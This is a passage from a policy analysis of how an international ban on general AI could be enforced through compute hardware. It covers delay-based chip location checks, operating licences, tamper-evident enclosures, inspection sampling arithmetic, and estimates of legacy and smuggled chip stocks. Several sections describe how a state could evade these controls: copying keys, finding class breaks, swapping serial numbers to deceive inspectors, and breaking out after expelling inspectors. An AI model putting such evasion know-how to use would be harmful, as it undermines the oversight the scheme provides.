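A chip can't reply to a location check if it is in a crate, has lost power, has broken down or has gone back to the factory for repair. Some data centres also keep their chips off the internet for security. If 1% of a fleet of a million chips failed to reply for such reasons, a violator could hide 10,000 diverted chips among 10,000 legitimate ones. The diverted chips could pass the draft treaty's training limit long before inspectors had checked every chip that didn't reply.

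Operating licences help here because the issuer can refuse to renew a chip's licence without proving why the chip did not respond. But when an isolated chip receives its licence on a memory stick, the delay can't be used to check the chip's location. An isolated data centre would therefore need a trusted landmark inside the building, or inspectors who bring one with them.

A chip can also be where it should be while someone in another country uses it. ChinaTalk's programme *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimated in November 2026 that rented computing abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing. The US Commerce Department had just issued a rule to limit such rentals, and the programme raised the possibility that the business would move from Malaysia to Virginia. A location check on the chips in Virginia would find nothing wrong. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term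 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, the identity of its user and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify.

The gap is larger for a ban than for export controls. A government could train a forbidden system in its own declared data centre without moving any chips, so every location check would remain accurate but fail to reveal the violation. Location checks therefore work mainly against theft, smuggling and the gradual removal of chips to a secret site. At declared sites, the ban has to rely on usage limits, inspectors and licence refusals.

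### Costs and inspections

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) finds delay-based schemes the most promising and estimates that setting one up and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. That estimate is plausible for the servers, which an operator can rent in existing data centres, but a working scheme also needs staff to keep records and follow up on alerts.

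In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a fuller assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. They judged each method by its accuracy, security and repeatability, and by whether a regulator could verify the result. They rated delay checks, which they call ping-based, and physical inspections highest. They found delay checks more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and also more robust than inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which the owner posts the hardware to an inspector. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found delay checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining delay checks with a small number of visits.

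They endorse the system with reservations. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expect the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they think its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

Inspections matter most when an owner has copied keys, because then all the replies look correct. A small random sample is enough to catch a large diversion. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips registered at a site are missing, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 16 are missing, the chance falls to about 5%, and the inspector would need to check about 1,700 chips to raise it to 95%. The draft treaty lets an owner keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, so failing to detect a loss of 16 may be tolerable at one site, but less so if the same owner can take 16 from each of a hundred sites.

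### Nvidia's software and the dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

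Foster has an interest in the bill, so Nvidia's own product is better evidence than his recollection. In December 2025 an Nvidia official described software that estimates a chip's location from the delay between it and Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The company later released it as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends Nvidia data such as temperature and power use. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reports that the data include network delay and that the chip signs them with a certificate installed at the factory.

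On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Its stated aim was to help fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no starting date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

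TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes cryptographic attestation only on the newer two generations. If that report is right, a check on an H100, which is a Hopper chip, would depend much more on software running on the owner's own server.

The industry's objection that these checks are untested therefore looks wrong for co-operative customers, at least for finding out which country a chip is in. The objection is fairer when the owner is trying to cheat. Nobody has shown that Fleet Intelligence can withstand an owner who has the chip in a laboratory, and the number of chips it covers is no guide to how many smuggled ones it would catch.

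### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are sent to, or change hands in, a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. The department would choose, so the act might not lead to delay checks.

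Rehman objects that an owner who knows when a periodic inspection is coming can move the evidence beforehand. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could address it by making the inspections random or giving very short notice.

By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final bill, Eastland reported on 4 December. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. If the act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline unchanged, the tracking requirement would be due by December 2027.

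The act's largest gap for enforcing a ban on general AI is that it covers only chips abroad. Chips in American data centres would need no tracking, although the United States has many of the world's largest AI developers. A second gap is that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act. That protects customers' privacy, but a rival government would learn nothing about where the chips are.

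### What could last for decades

The servers are the easiest part to keep working. An operator can replace one without touching any chip, and the speed of light, on which the method depends, won't change. Rival governments could each run their own servers, sending challenges from their own landmarks and trusting only their own clocks. This would partly address the concerns of China, whose cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as American backdoors. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the servers, which makes sense for export controls but would hardly satisfy China under a treaty.

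Each government would have to be sure that nobody had moved its landmarks, because if a state moved a landmark together with the chips, the delay would stay the same. A foreign landmark could be kept in an embassy or a room that inspectors have sealed, but in a large country even that might be hundreds of kilometres from the data centre. For the most important sites, only a landmark in the building would be close enough to be useful.

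The registry is harder to maintain. It has to match every chip's public key to an owner and an approved place, and stay correct through sales, repairs, bankruptcies and scrapping. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even when the chip changes owners. If 1% of entries became wrong each year and nobody corrected them, about 49,000 chips in a fleet of a million would have bad records after five years. Inspectors would then spend their time on clerical mistakes, which would be hard to tell apart from real diversions.

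The duty to report and investigate would probably fail before the technology did. It depends on governments continuing to pay people to investigate alerts, most of which turn out to have innocent causes. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, already struggles to verify where chips go, and IAPS attributes this largely to its small budget and outdated technology. Such a failure could come within a few years. It would be easy to measure, because more chips would go over 30 days without reporting or an explanation, and the time between an alert and a visit would grow.

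Copied keys would leave no such evidence. Replies would still arrive on time, and the statistics might even improve as decoys replaced unreliable machines. Inspectors would therefore have to open servers at random for as long as the ban lasted, even at sites with perfect records.

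## Protecting the lock from a state that holds the chip

Operating licences and location checks both fail if the chip's owner can copy its private key or disable its security code. Most computer security is meant to stop people who attack over the internet or rent part of a shared machine. The lock on an AI chip also has to stop someone who can work on the chip in a laboratory and may work for a rich government.

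The manufacturer must settle the physical defences before production begins, and can change only the firmware afterwards. The government can study the chip for as long as that design stays in service, using tools that may not have existed when the chip was designed. O'Gara and colleagues note that equipment for examining and altering chips is becoming cheaper and more capable. Manufacturers need similar equipment to find faults in their own products, so it would be hard to ban. The government needs to find only one method that works, and it can afford to ruin chips in the search. Two hundred H100s at $30,000 each cost $6 million.

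### Three kinds of adversary

How strong the lock must be depends on how much the chip's owner will spend to break it and how much the owner fears being caught. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner spends little on attacks and is very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will spend a lot but still doesn't want to be caught. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner will spend very large sums and doesn't care who finds out.

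Petrie and Aarne give a rough idea of how many people each kind of violator could use. A company evading domestic rules would have to rely on a few trusted employees, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. A state that had openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands.

How a defence is classified also depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some attackers can afford, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can manage it. A chip can therefore stop being tamper-proof just because the tools become cheaper. Tamper evidence, a more modest aim, lets an inspector see quickly that someone has interfered with the chip but doesn't stop them.

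CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It proposed starting with firmware licences, then moving to tamper-evident chips for places that inspectors can visit, and finally to tamper-proof chips that need fewer visits. CNAS's estimate covers both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, and seems optimistic for tamper-proofing against a state. Scher and colleagues took a figure of two to five years from the same study, but it applies only to a state that cheats in secret.

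### Sealing the chip

Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who writes the blog bunnie studios, says that the only defence, ultimately, against someone reading a stored secret directly from the material of a chip is to erase the secret when tampering is detected. A secure enclosure therefore has to detect an intruder and erase the secret before the intruder reaches it.

One way to detect tampering is to run a fine conductor through the walls of the enclosure and keep measuring its electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts or moves it. Another is to send radio waves around the inside and measure how they reflect. Other sensors can detect radiation, light, and unusual temperatures or voltages. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. A battery keeps them running if someone unplugs the machine.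 O'Gara and colleagues would also keep the power on during shipping, since an attacker could otherwise start work on a chip before it reached its owner.

Erasing the keys is enough to protect confidential data, but to enforce a ban, the chip must also stop working. The designer could encrypt firmware that the chip needs and have the enclosure erase the decryption key. Petrie and Aarne point out that the attacker would then need only one working copy of the firmware to revive all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They therefore consider damaging the chip permanently. A capacitor could send a destructive voltage through essential circuits, or a reactive layer on the chip could burn it. A manufacturer could also build thousands or millions of one-time electrical switches into the chip and trip them when the sensors detect an intruder. The capacitor could be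 added to existing designs, but the switches would have to be built into a new chip.

Some enclosures calculate their key each time the machine starts instead of storing it. A circuit measures small manufacturing variations in the wall, which are unique to each enclosure, and derives the key from them. Opening the enclosure changes the wall, so the circuit can no longer produce the right key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. It works without a battery, so it suits chips in storage or transit. But calculating the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, and the key is present in the circuits whenever the chip uses it. A running chip therefore also needs active sensors. O'Gara and colleagues describe a combined design in which the same circuit reads the wall at start-up and then monitors it for intrusion.

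AI chips are hard to seal because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker an opening. Most earlier research on hardware security concerned smartcards and other low-power devices. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the cooling liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop at the wall.

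AI chips break down often. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. If technicians had to open an enclosure for each repair, a large data centre would have broken seals every day, and tampering could pass for maintenance. Designers could put spare chips in each sealed unit to keep it working after a few failures. Larger units are easier to design and cool, but an attacker who opens one gets all the chips inside.

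False alarms are also expensive if the response destroys the chip. Suppose each enclosure averages one false alarm every thousand years. A fleet of a million would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million at H100 prices, and a training run on 10,000 chips would lose one about every five weeks. Operators could tolerate those losses, but they would be much less willing to risk a cooling failure that triggered every temperature sensor in a building. A government might also fear that a rival could trigger the response deliberately.

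Small security devices are the best evidence that good enclosures are possible. In April 2025 four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne found no public report of anyone breaking them. But the makers disclose little about the defences, and outsiders don't know how well they would withstand an attack by a state. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) had proposed mechanisms that would be fully open to audit and robust even against states. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably compromise the best existing enclosures, and that the cost of compromising each additional device was difficult to estimate.

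### Designs that rivals can check

A state that helps to design or manufacture the lock could also leave a subtle weakness in it for its own later use. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. Publishing the design would let other governments look for them.

Keeping the chip's design secret might slow an attacker, and Petrie and Aarne say such secrecy is common in hardware security because attackers have more of an advantage there than in cryptography. But it is a poor basis for a scheme that may last decades, because a determined state will probably obtain the drawings at some point, and the other members would have no way to tell.

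Rivals would still have to check that the chips match the published design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) considers the same problem for the protected areas of processors used by blockchain services. Users of these currently have to trust the manufacturer, and the paper suggests combining open hardware, duplicate components, keys derived from manufacturing variation, and imaging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare each layer with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so the paper suggests dividing the work among several teams and examining only the parts that matter for security. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the approved security circuit controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

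Inspectors could also examine a chip without destroying it, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. *Name that Ware, January 2023* (bunnie studios, 2023) explains that an infrared photograph can be used to check a chip's construction at a coarse level. Inspectors could photograph many more chips than they could test destructively. They might notice a missing block of circuitry but would probably miss a small alteration.

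### The unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for international agreements, one of which relies on security features in the AI chips. They consider that layer the most informative about what the chips are doing, but list six reasons to doubt its security.

The industry has a mixed record of securing hardware. Researchers have defeated commercial trusted hardware from several leading companies, and in 2025 KU Leuven, a Belgian university, reported an attack on cloud servers that could leave no trace. But some products have become much harder to break over the years.

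Chip companies also rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia's AI chips lack a separate security module. Even companies that reward people for reporting flaws seldom pay more than $100,000, far less than a state might offer for a way around a treaty. Better security can also make a chip slower or delay its release, and customers pay for speed. A ban could change these habits quickly by forbidding the sale of chips that had not passed an independent attack test. CNAS recommended starting with a public prize for anyone who finds weaknesses in current AI chips.

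Stricter sales rules would do less to reduce distrust. The verifying government may not trust the companies that design and make the chips, or the people who run the building where the chips are kept. It can ask to examine designs and install cameras, but such measures expose commercial or military secrets.

The most serious problem for a long ban is that manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Once someone found such a flaw, governments would have to pay for new chips, switch off the old ones or keep using them under closer inspection. They would probably choose inspection, at least at first. The scheme therefore needs enough trained staff from the start, even if the locks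 are expected to reduce the inspectors' work.

Baker and colleagues think that without a major effort, mechanisms on AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws that let owners get around them. They propose putting the security in separate devices attached to the AI chips, much like a retrofitted guarantee processor. Governments can replace these devices without replacing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) goes further and proposes monitoring the connection between an entire data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust each processor inside.

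MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes how to protect a site with this kind of monitoring, using cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, guards and unannounced hardware inspections. The parts are estimated to cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, or under $5 million for a $500 million cluster. That price makes this a good option where inspectors are welcome, but a government that had expelled them could disconnect the equipment.

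### What engineers have built since 2024

Nvidia made the largest commercial advance in January 2026, when it announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection between them and is the first to offer rack-wide confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. Earlier Nvidia products offered this for single chips. The encryption should make it harder to steal an AI model from a shared data centre, but restraining the rack's owner is a different task.

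A chip could also be designed to respond to tampering by destroying itself. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described tests of a way to make a graphics chip self-destruct, using products that anyone can buy. The manufacturer could package this mechanism and a tamper sensor with the chip at the factory. Detecting tampering is harder than destroying the chip, because the sensor has to catch a skilled intruder in time without being triggered by a repair or a power surge.

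Neither of these is a public test of a complete AI chip and enclosure against attackers with a state's resources, and little money has gone into producing one. Baker and colleagues found little or no work under way in early 2025 on the specific problems they list. They counted $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for chip-embedded mechanisms the next year. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system; the upper figure is about the price of 3,300 H100s.

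Petrie and Aarne's plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be fitted to existing data centres in one to three years. Adapting known methods would take two to ten person-years, which one laboratory could manage. If the work began in January 2027, the first enclosures could be in use between 2028 and 2030. There is no comparable date for tamper-proof enclosures, which Petrie and Aarne would make a separate project, possibly led by governments with access to classified research.

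### First illustration: the cost of freeing 10,000 chips

Suppose it costs a state $100 million to learn to defeat a lock, and another $50,000 in skilled labour and equipment to free each chip. These figures are invented, since nobody has published reliable ones. Freeing 10,000 chips would then cost $600 million. If the state found a class break, which works on every chip of the design at almost no extra cost, the total would stay close to $100 million.

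| Chips freed | Cost at $50,000 a chip | Cost with a class break |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $150 million | $100 million |
| 10,000 | $600 million | $100 million |
| 100,000 | $5.1 billion | $100 million |

Even $600 million, only twice the price of the chips, would not deter a large state that expected a decisive advantage from general AI. The work required on each chip helps more by delaying the state than by adding to its costs. The state can do the initial research years in advance, in a secret laboratory, so that stage may give other governments no warning. But it can't unlock thousands of chips in a declared data centre until it is ready to expel the inspectors.

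Suppose the state has 100,000 locked H100s and can free 150 a day, adding them to the training run as they become available. The run would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^27 FLOP in about 13 months. If a class break freed all 100,000 chips at once, it would reach 10^24 in 2.8 hours and 10^27 in 117 days. Having to work on each chip separately therefore gives other governments roughly nine extra months if the limit is 10^27 FLOP, but less than two extra weeks if it is 10^24.

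Designers should therefore worry more about class breaks than about the cost of breaking the first chip. Each chip needs its own secrets, so that learning one doesn't help with the next, and no master key or missing piece of firmware should unlock them all. Petrie's mixture of security blocks applies the same idea within a single chip. Firmware is the hardest part to vary, because every chip of a design normally runs the same code. If that code has a flaw, an attack that exploits it could be shared as a download. The manufacturer can fix the flaw, but a state that has left the agreement would refuse the update.

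### Second illustration: inspecting 300 chips

Suppose a state has secretly altered 1% of its chips, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. The chance that all 300 are untouched is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided the alteration is visible. That chance depends heavily on the share of chips altered and very little on the size of the fleet.

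| Share altered | Altered chips in a fleet of a million | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |

Repeated visits help when only a small share of the chips has been altered. If inspectors took a new random sample of 300 chips every month, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips would rise from 26% after one visit to about 97% after a year. This assumes that the altered chips stay where inspectors can sample them. A state could try to keep them in a building it had declared off limits for military reasons, so the random selection has to cover every site.

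The weak assumption is that inspectors would recognise an altered chip when they saw one. If they did so only half the time, a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of exposing the tampering, and they would need to sample about 600 to get back to 95%. If the alteration left no visible trace, no sample would be large enough. Taking chips apart would reveal more, but destroying 300 H100s would cost $9 million a round, or $108 million a year for monthly inspections.

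A good seal makes tampering easier to detect, because inspectors only have to see that someone opened the enclosure. They can record each seal's unique pattern when they fit it and check the seal against that record on later visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and cameras from nuclear inspections. They acknowledge that some older seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to open and restore a large share of a data centre's enclosures without anyone noticing. Round-the-clock cameras would make this harder still. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly uses them to supplement its inspections.

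### When the state fears being caught

Tamper evidence works well against a state that benefits from the agreement and would lose a lot if it were caught cheating. With a 95% chance of discovery, cheating makes sense only if the gain from the forbidden system is nearly as large as the punishment. The state also can't be sure which alterations inspectors can recognise, and inspectors may keep images and re-examine them years later with better methods.

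Inspections have to be frequent enough to find freed chips before they finish a banned run. At Aguirre's proposed starting cap of 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 freed H100s would need 3.2 years to reach the cap, so monthly inspectors would have dozens of chances to find them. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, 1,000 chips would need only 12 days, and a monthly inspection might find the broken seals after the run was over. The evidence could still justify a punishment, and fear of punishment might be enough to deter the run. But a government that wants to be able to stop the run needs continuous cameras or inspectors who stay on site.

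Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider monitoring chips in known buildings more durable than finding hidden ones. Once every chip is in a monitored building, inspectors watch each one, whatever the compute limit is. If monitoring leaves too much doubt, the operator can cut power to the whole building from a single point. The argument is sound as long as the operator obeys. The paper deliberately leaves sovereignty aside, but in an open breakout the operator may be working for the state breaking the ban.

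### When the state breaks out openly

Tamper evidence won't stop a state that has decided to leave the ban, because the state will expel the inspectors and everyone will know about the violation the same day. Any further delay must come from expiring licences and from enclosures that resist opening or destroy the chip. Based on Petrie and Aarne's assessment of current enclosures, other governments should assume that the state will eventually break the lock.

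The covert and open cases may also involve the same state, which studies the lock in secret for five years and acts openly only in the last month. The research stage is hard to detect because it requires few chips. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves undeclared could be enough for a laboratory, and chips reported as broken or scrapped could supply more. Inspectors who check 300 chips a month in the declared data centres would probably never see the chips used for this research. One remedy is to require owners to return every failed or retired chip that has a lock, and to count even small numbers of locked chips.

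A class break found in this way would probably be the first failure, and it could come within a few years of a new lock's introduction. The data centres would show no sign of it until the state used it. The coalition's best available warning would come from running its own laboratories to attack every approved design for as long as it stayed in service. The laboratories should measure both whether the lock can be broken and how many chips a day a well-equipped state could free. If other governments needed three months to respond, and they found that the state could complete a forbidden run in two, the coalition would have to withdraw that design or reduce the number of such chips in any one country before anyone had broken the rules.

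## Finding and retiring chips made before the rules

On the day a ban begins, nearly every AI chip in the world will be a legacy chip, made before the rules required any lock. The coalition has to find these chips before it can control them, and some owners will have good reason not to report them.

### The world's stock

The fullest public counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia designed about half of them, and its chips supplied over 66% of the computing power. Their combined computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents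 were running, assuming new chips take three months to install.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, so owners received about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held through 2026, owners received another 33 million, bringing the stock to a little over 50 million by the end of the year.

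About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The coalition could therefore account for most of the world's AI chips by dealing with these five American companies. But the remaining 29% was equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s.

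These estimates are too rough to reveal a hidden stock. Most of the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the totals include chips that owners have since scrapped. Even a 1% error in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000 H100-equivalents. The coalition would need the manufacturers' records of each chip's serial number and first buyer, and would then have to trace the chip through every later sale.

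### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

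Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI discounted this total for doubtful allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a central figure of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a share of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

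Other estimates are also very uncertain. Epoch AI cites a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases account for most of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia took inventory of Megaspeed's sites, it found only about 86,000. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

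Customs records show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Searches for individual chips in public documents find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

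Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, and the government could probably find many of them if it tried. But if China joined a ban, other members wouldn't know how many chips to expect in its declaration. It could declare 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents or 1.5 million, and either number would fit Epoch AI's estimate. China would have similar doubts about the United States, where a 1% error in the estimated 2025 stock would be about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

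### Why a small share can still be dangerous

New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the old ones could still be used to break a ban. A violator needs only enough chips for one forbidden training run, because nobody else is allowed to stay ahead by training something larger. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Ignoring old chips may be reasonable for export controls, which aim to keep one country ahead of another.

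A thousand H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 can reach it in 2.8 hours. If someone hides 100,000 H100s while the world's stock grows from 20 million to 200 million, the hidden share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, but those chips can still reach the limit in 2.8 hours.

The lower the compute limit, the smaller the hidden stock of chips that matters. A coalition with Aguirre's starting cap of 10^27 FLOP could concentrate on hidden stocks of several thousand chips or more, whereas one with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to worry about stocks of a few hundred chips.

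Old chips also stay dangerous after developers stop training frontier models on them. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Developers move on because newer chips do more computing per dollar and per watt, but the old ones usually still work. A violator who can't buy new chips without locks would keep using old ones, and better algorithms could make those more useful over time.

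### Bringing the chips in

Under the draft treaty, members have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a monitored facility. They then update their registers every 90 days, and inspectors supervise the destruction of chips. Many of the chips could probably stay where they are, because inspectors can visit large cloud data centres. Universities and small companies with a few dozen chips are more likely to have to move or sell them.

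An owner with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 117 days, three days before the first deadline for declaring the chips. The training limits should therefore apply from the first day, and inspectors should start with the largest sites. The registers are updated every 90 days, which is too slow to catch a run in progress, since 1,000 missing chips could complete seven runs of 10^24 FLOP between updates. The registers are still useful for working out how many chips are missing.

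Scher and colleagues propose finding undeclared chips through a combination of sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Power use gives a rough idea of how well these methods might work. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. The last column below is a judgement based mainly on those figures.

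| H100s at one site | Power when running | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 2.8 hours | Very good: it needs a major power supply and large cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Fairly good, unless it is inside a military base or another large power user |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Poor without sales records or an informant |
| 100 | 140 kW | 117 days | Very poor: it could pass for an ordinary business |

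If the limit is 10^24, sites of around 1,000 chips are the hardest problem, because they are small enough to hide and can finish a run in under two weeks. The newest legacy chips will be easier to hide than H100s of the same total speed, because leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Chips in storage use no power, so investigators would have to learn of them from records or from people who know about them, or wait until someone started installing them.

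An owner could also split 1,000 H100s among 63 buildings, with no more than 16 in each. Slow connections between the buildings would hamper training, but the owner could bring the chips together later. Sellers should therefore have to report every AI chip they sell, including those in sets too small to need monitoring.

A register is only useful if inspectors can tell which chip they are looking at. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee quotes an investigation by the news site The Information into how smugglers deceived inspectors. When the smugglers learned an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other equipment. Inspectors should therefore check each chip's signature or manufacturing fingerprint instead of trusting its label.

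### Retrofit, guard, buy back or destroy

Retrofitting wastes the least computing power. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.6 million Nvidia H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. New firmware might make such chips require operating licences, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can refuse to install it. The coalition also can't retrofit chips it hasn't found.

Guarding the chips can start immediately and requires no new engineering. It works much better for large data centres than for hundreds of small sites, because a few inspectors and cameras can cover thousands of chips in one place. But a government can expel the guards and keep the chips.

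Buying chips back could work for owners who would rather have the money, such as universities and failing cloud companies, but a state that wants the chips for a secret programme won't sell at any price. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion. Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price or more, so a buyer might have to offer at least $6 billion. Owners may hold out if they expect the ban to make unlocked chips scarcer. To discourage this, governments could offer an amnesty and a high price for the first few months, then reduce the price on a published schedule.

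Destroying a chip is the only option a later government can't reverse. The draft treaty doesn't call for destroying the whole stock, but destroying only the oldest chips would cost much less. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s in 2022 and 2023. Together they have the computing power of only about 320,000 H100s, or 1.6% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Destroying them would take a million chips off the register, though some owners would need replacements.

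The coalition will probably need all four methods. It could guard everything it finds at the start, retrofit the newer chips, buy up small lots and destroy the oldest chips as their owners replace them. Owners should have to hand in failed legacy chips as well as failed chips with locks. Otherwise, an owner with a million chips, of which 5% failed each year, could report that 9% had failed and take 40,000 working chips off the register every year.

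### Gaming cards

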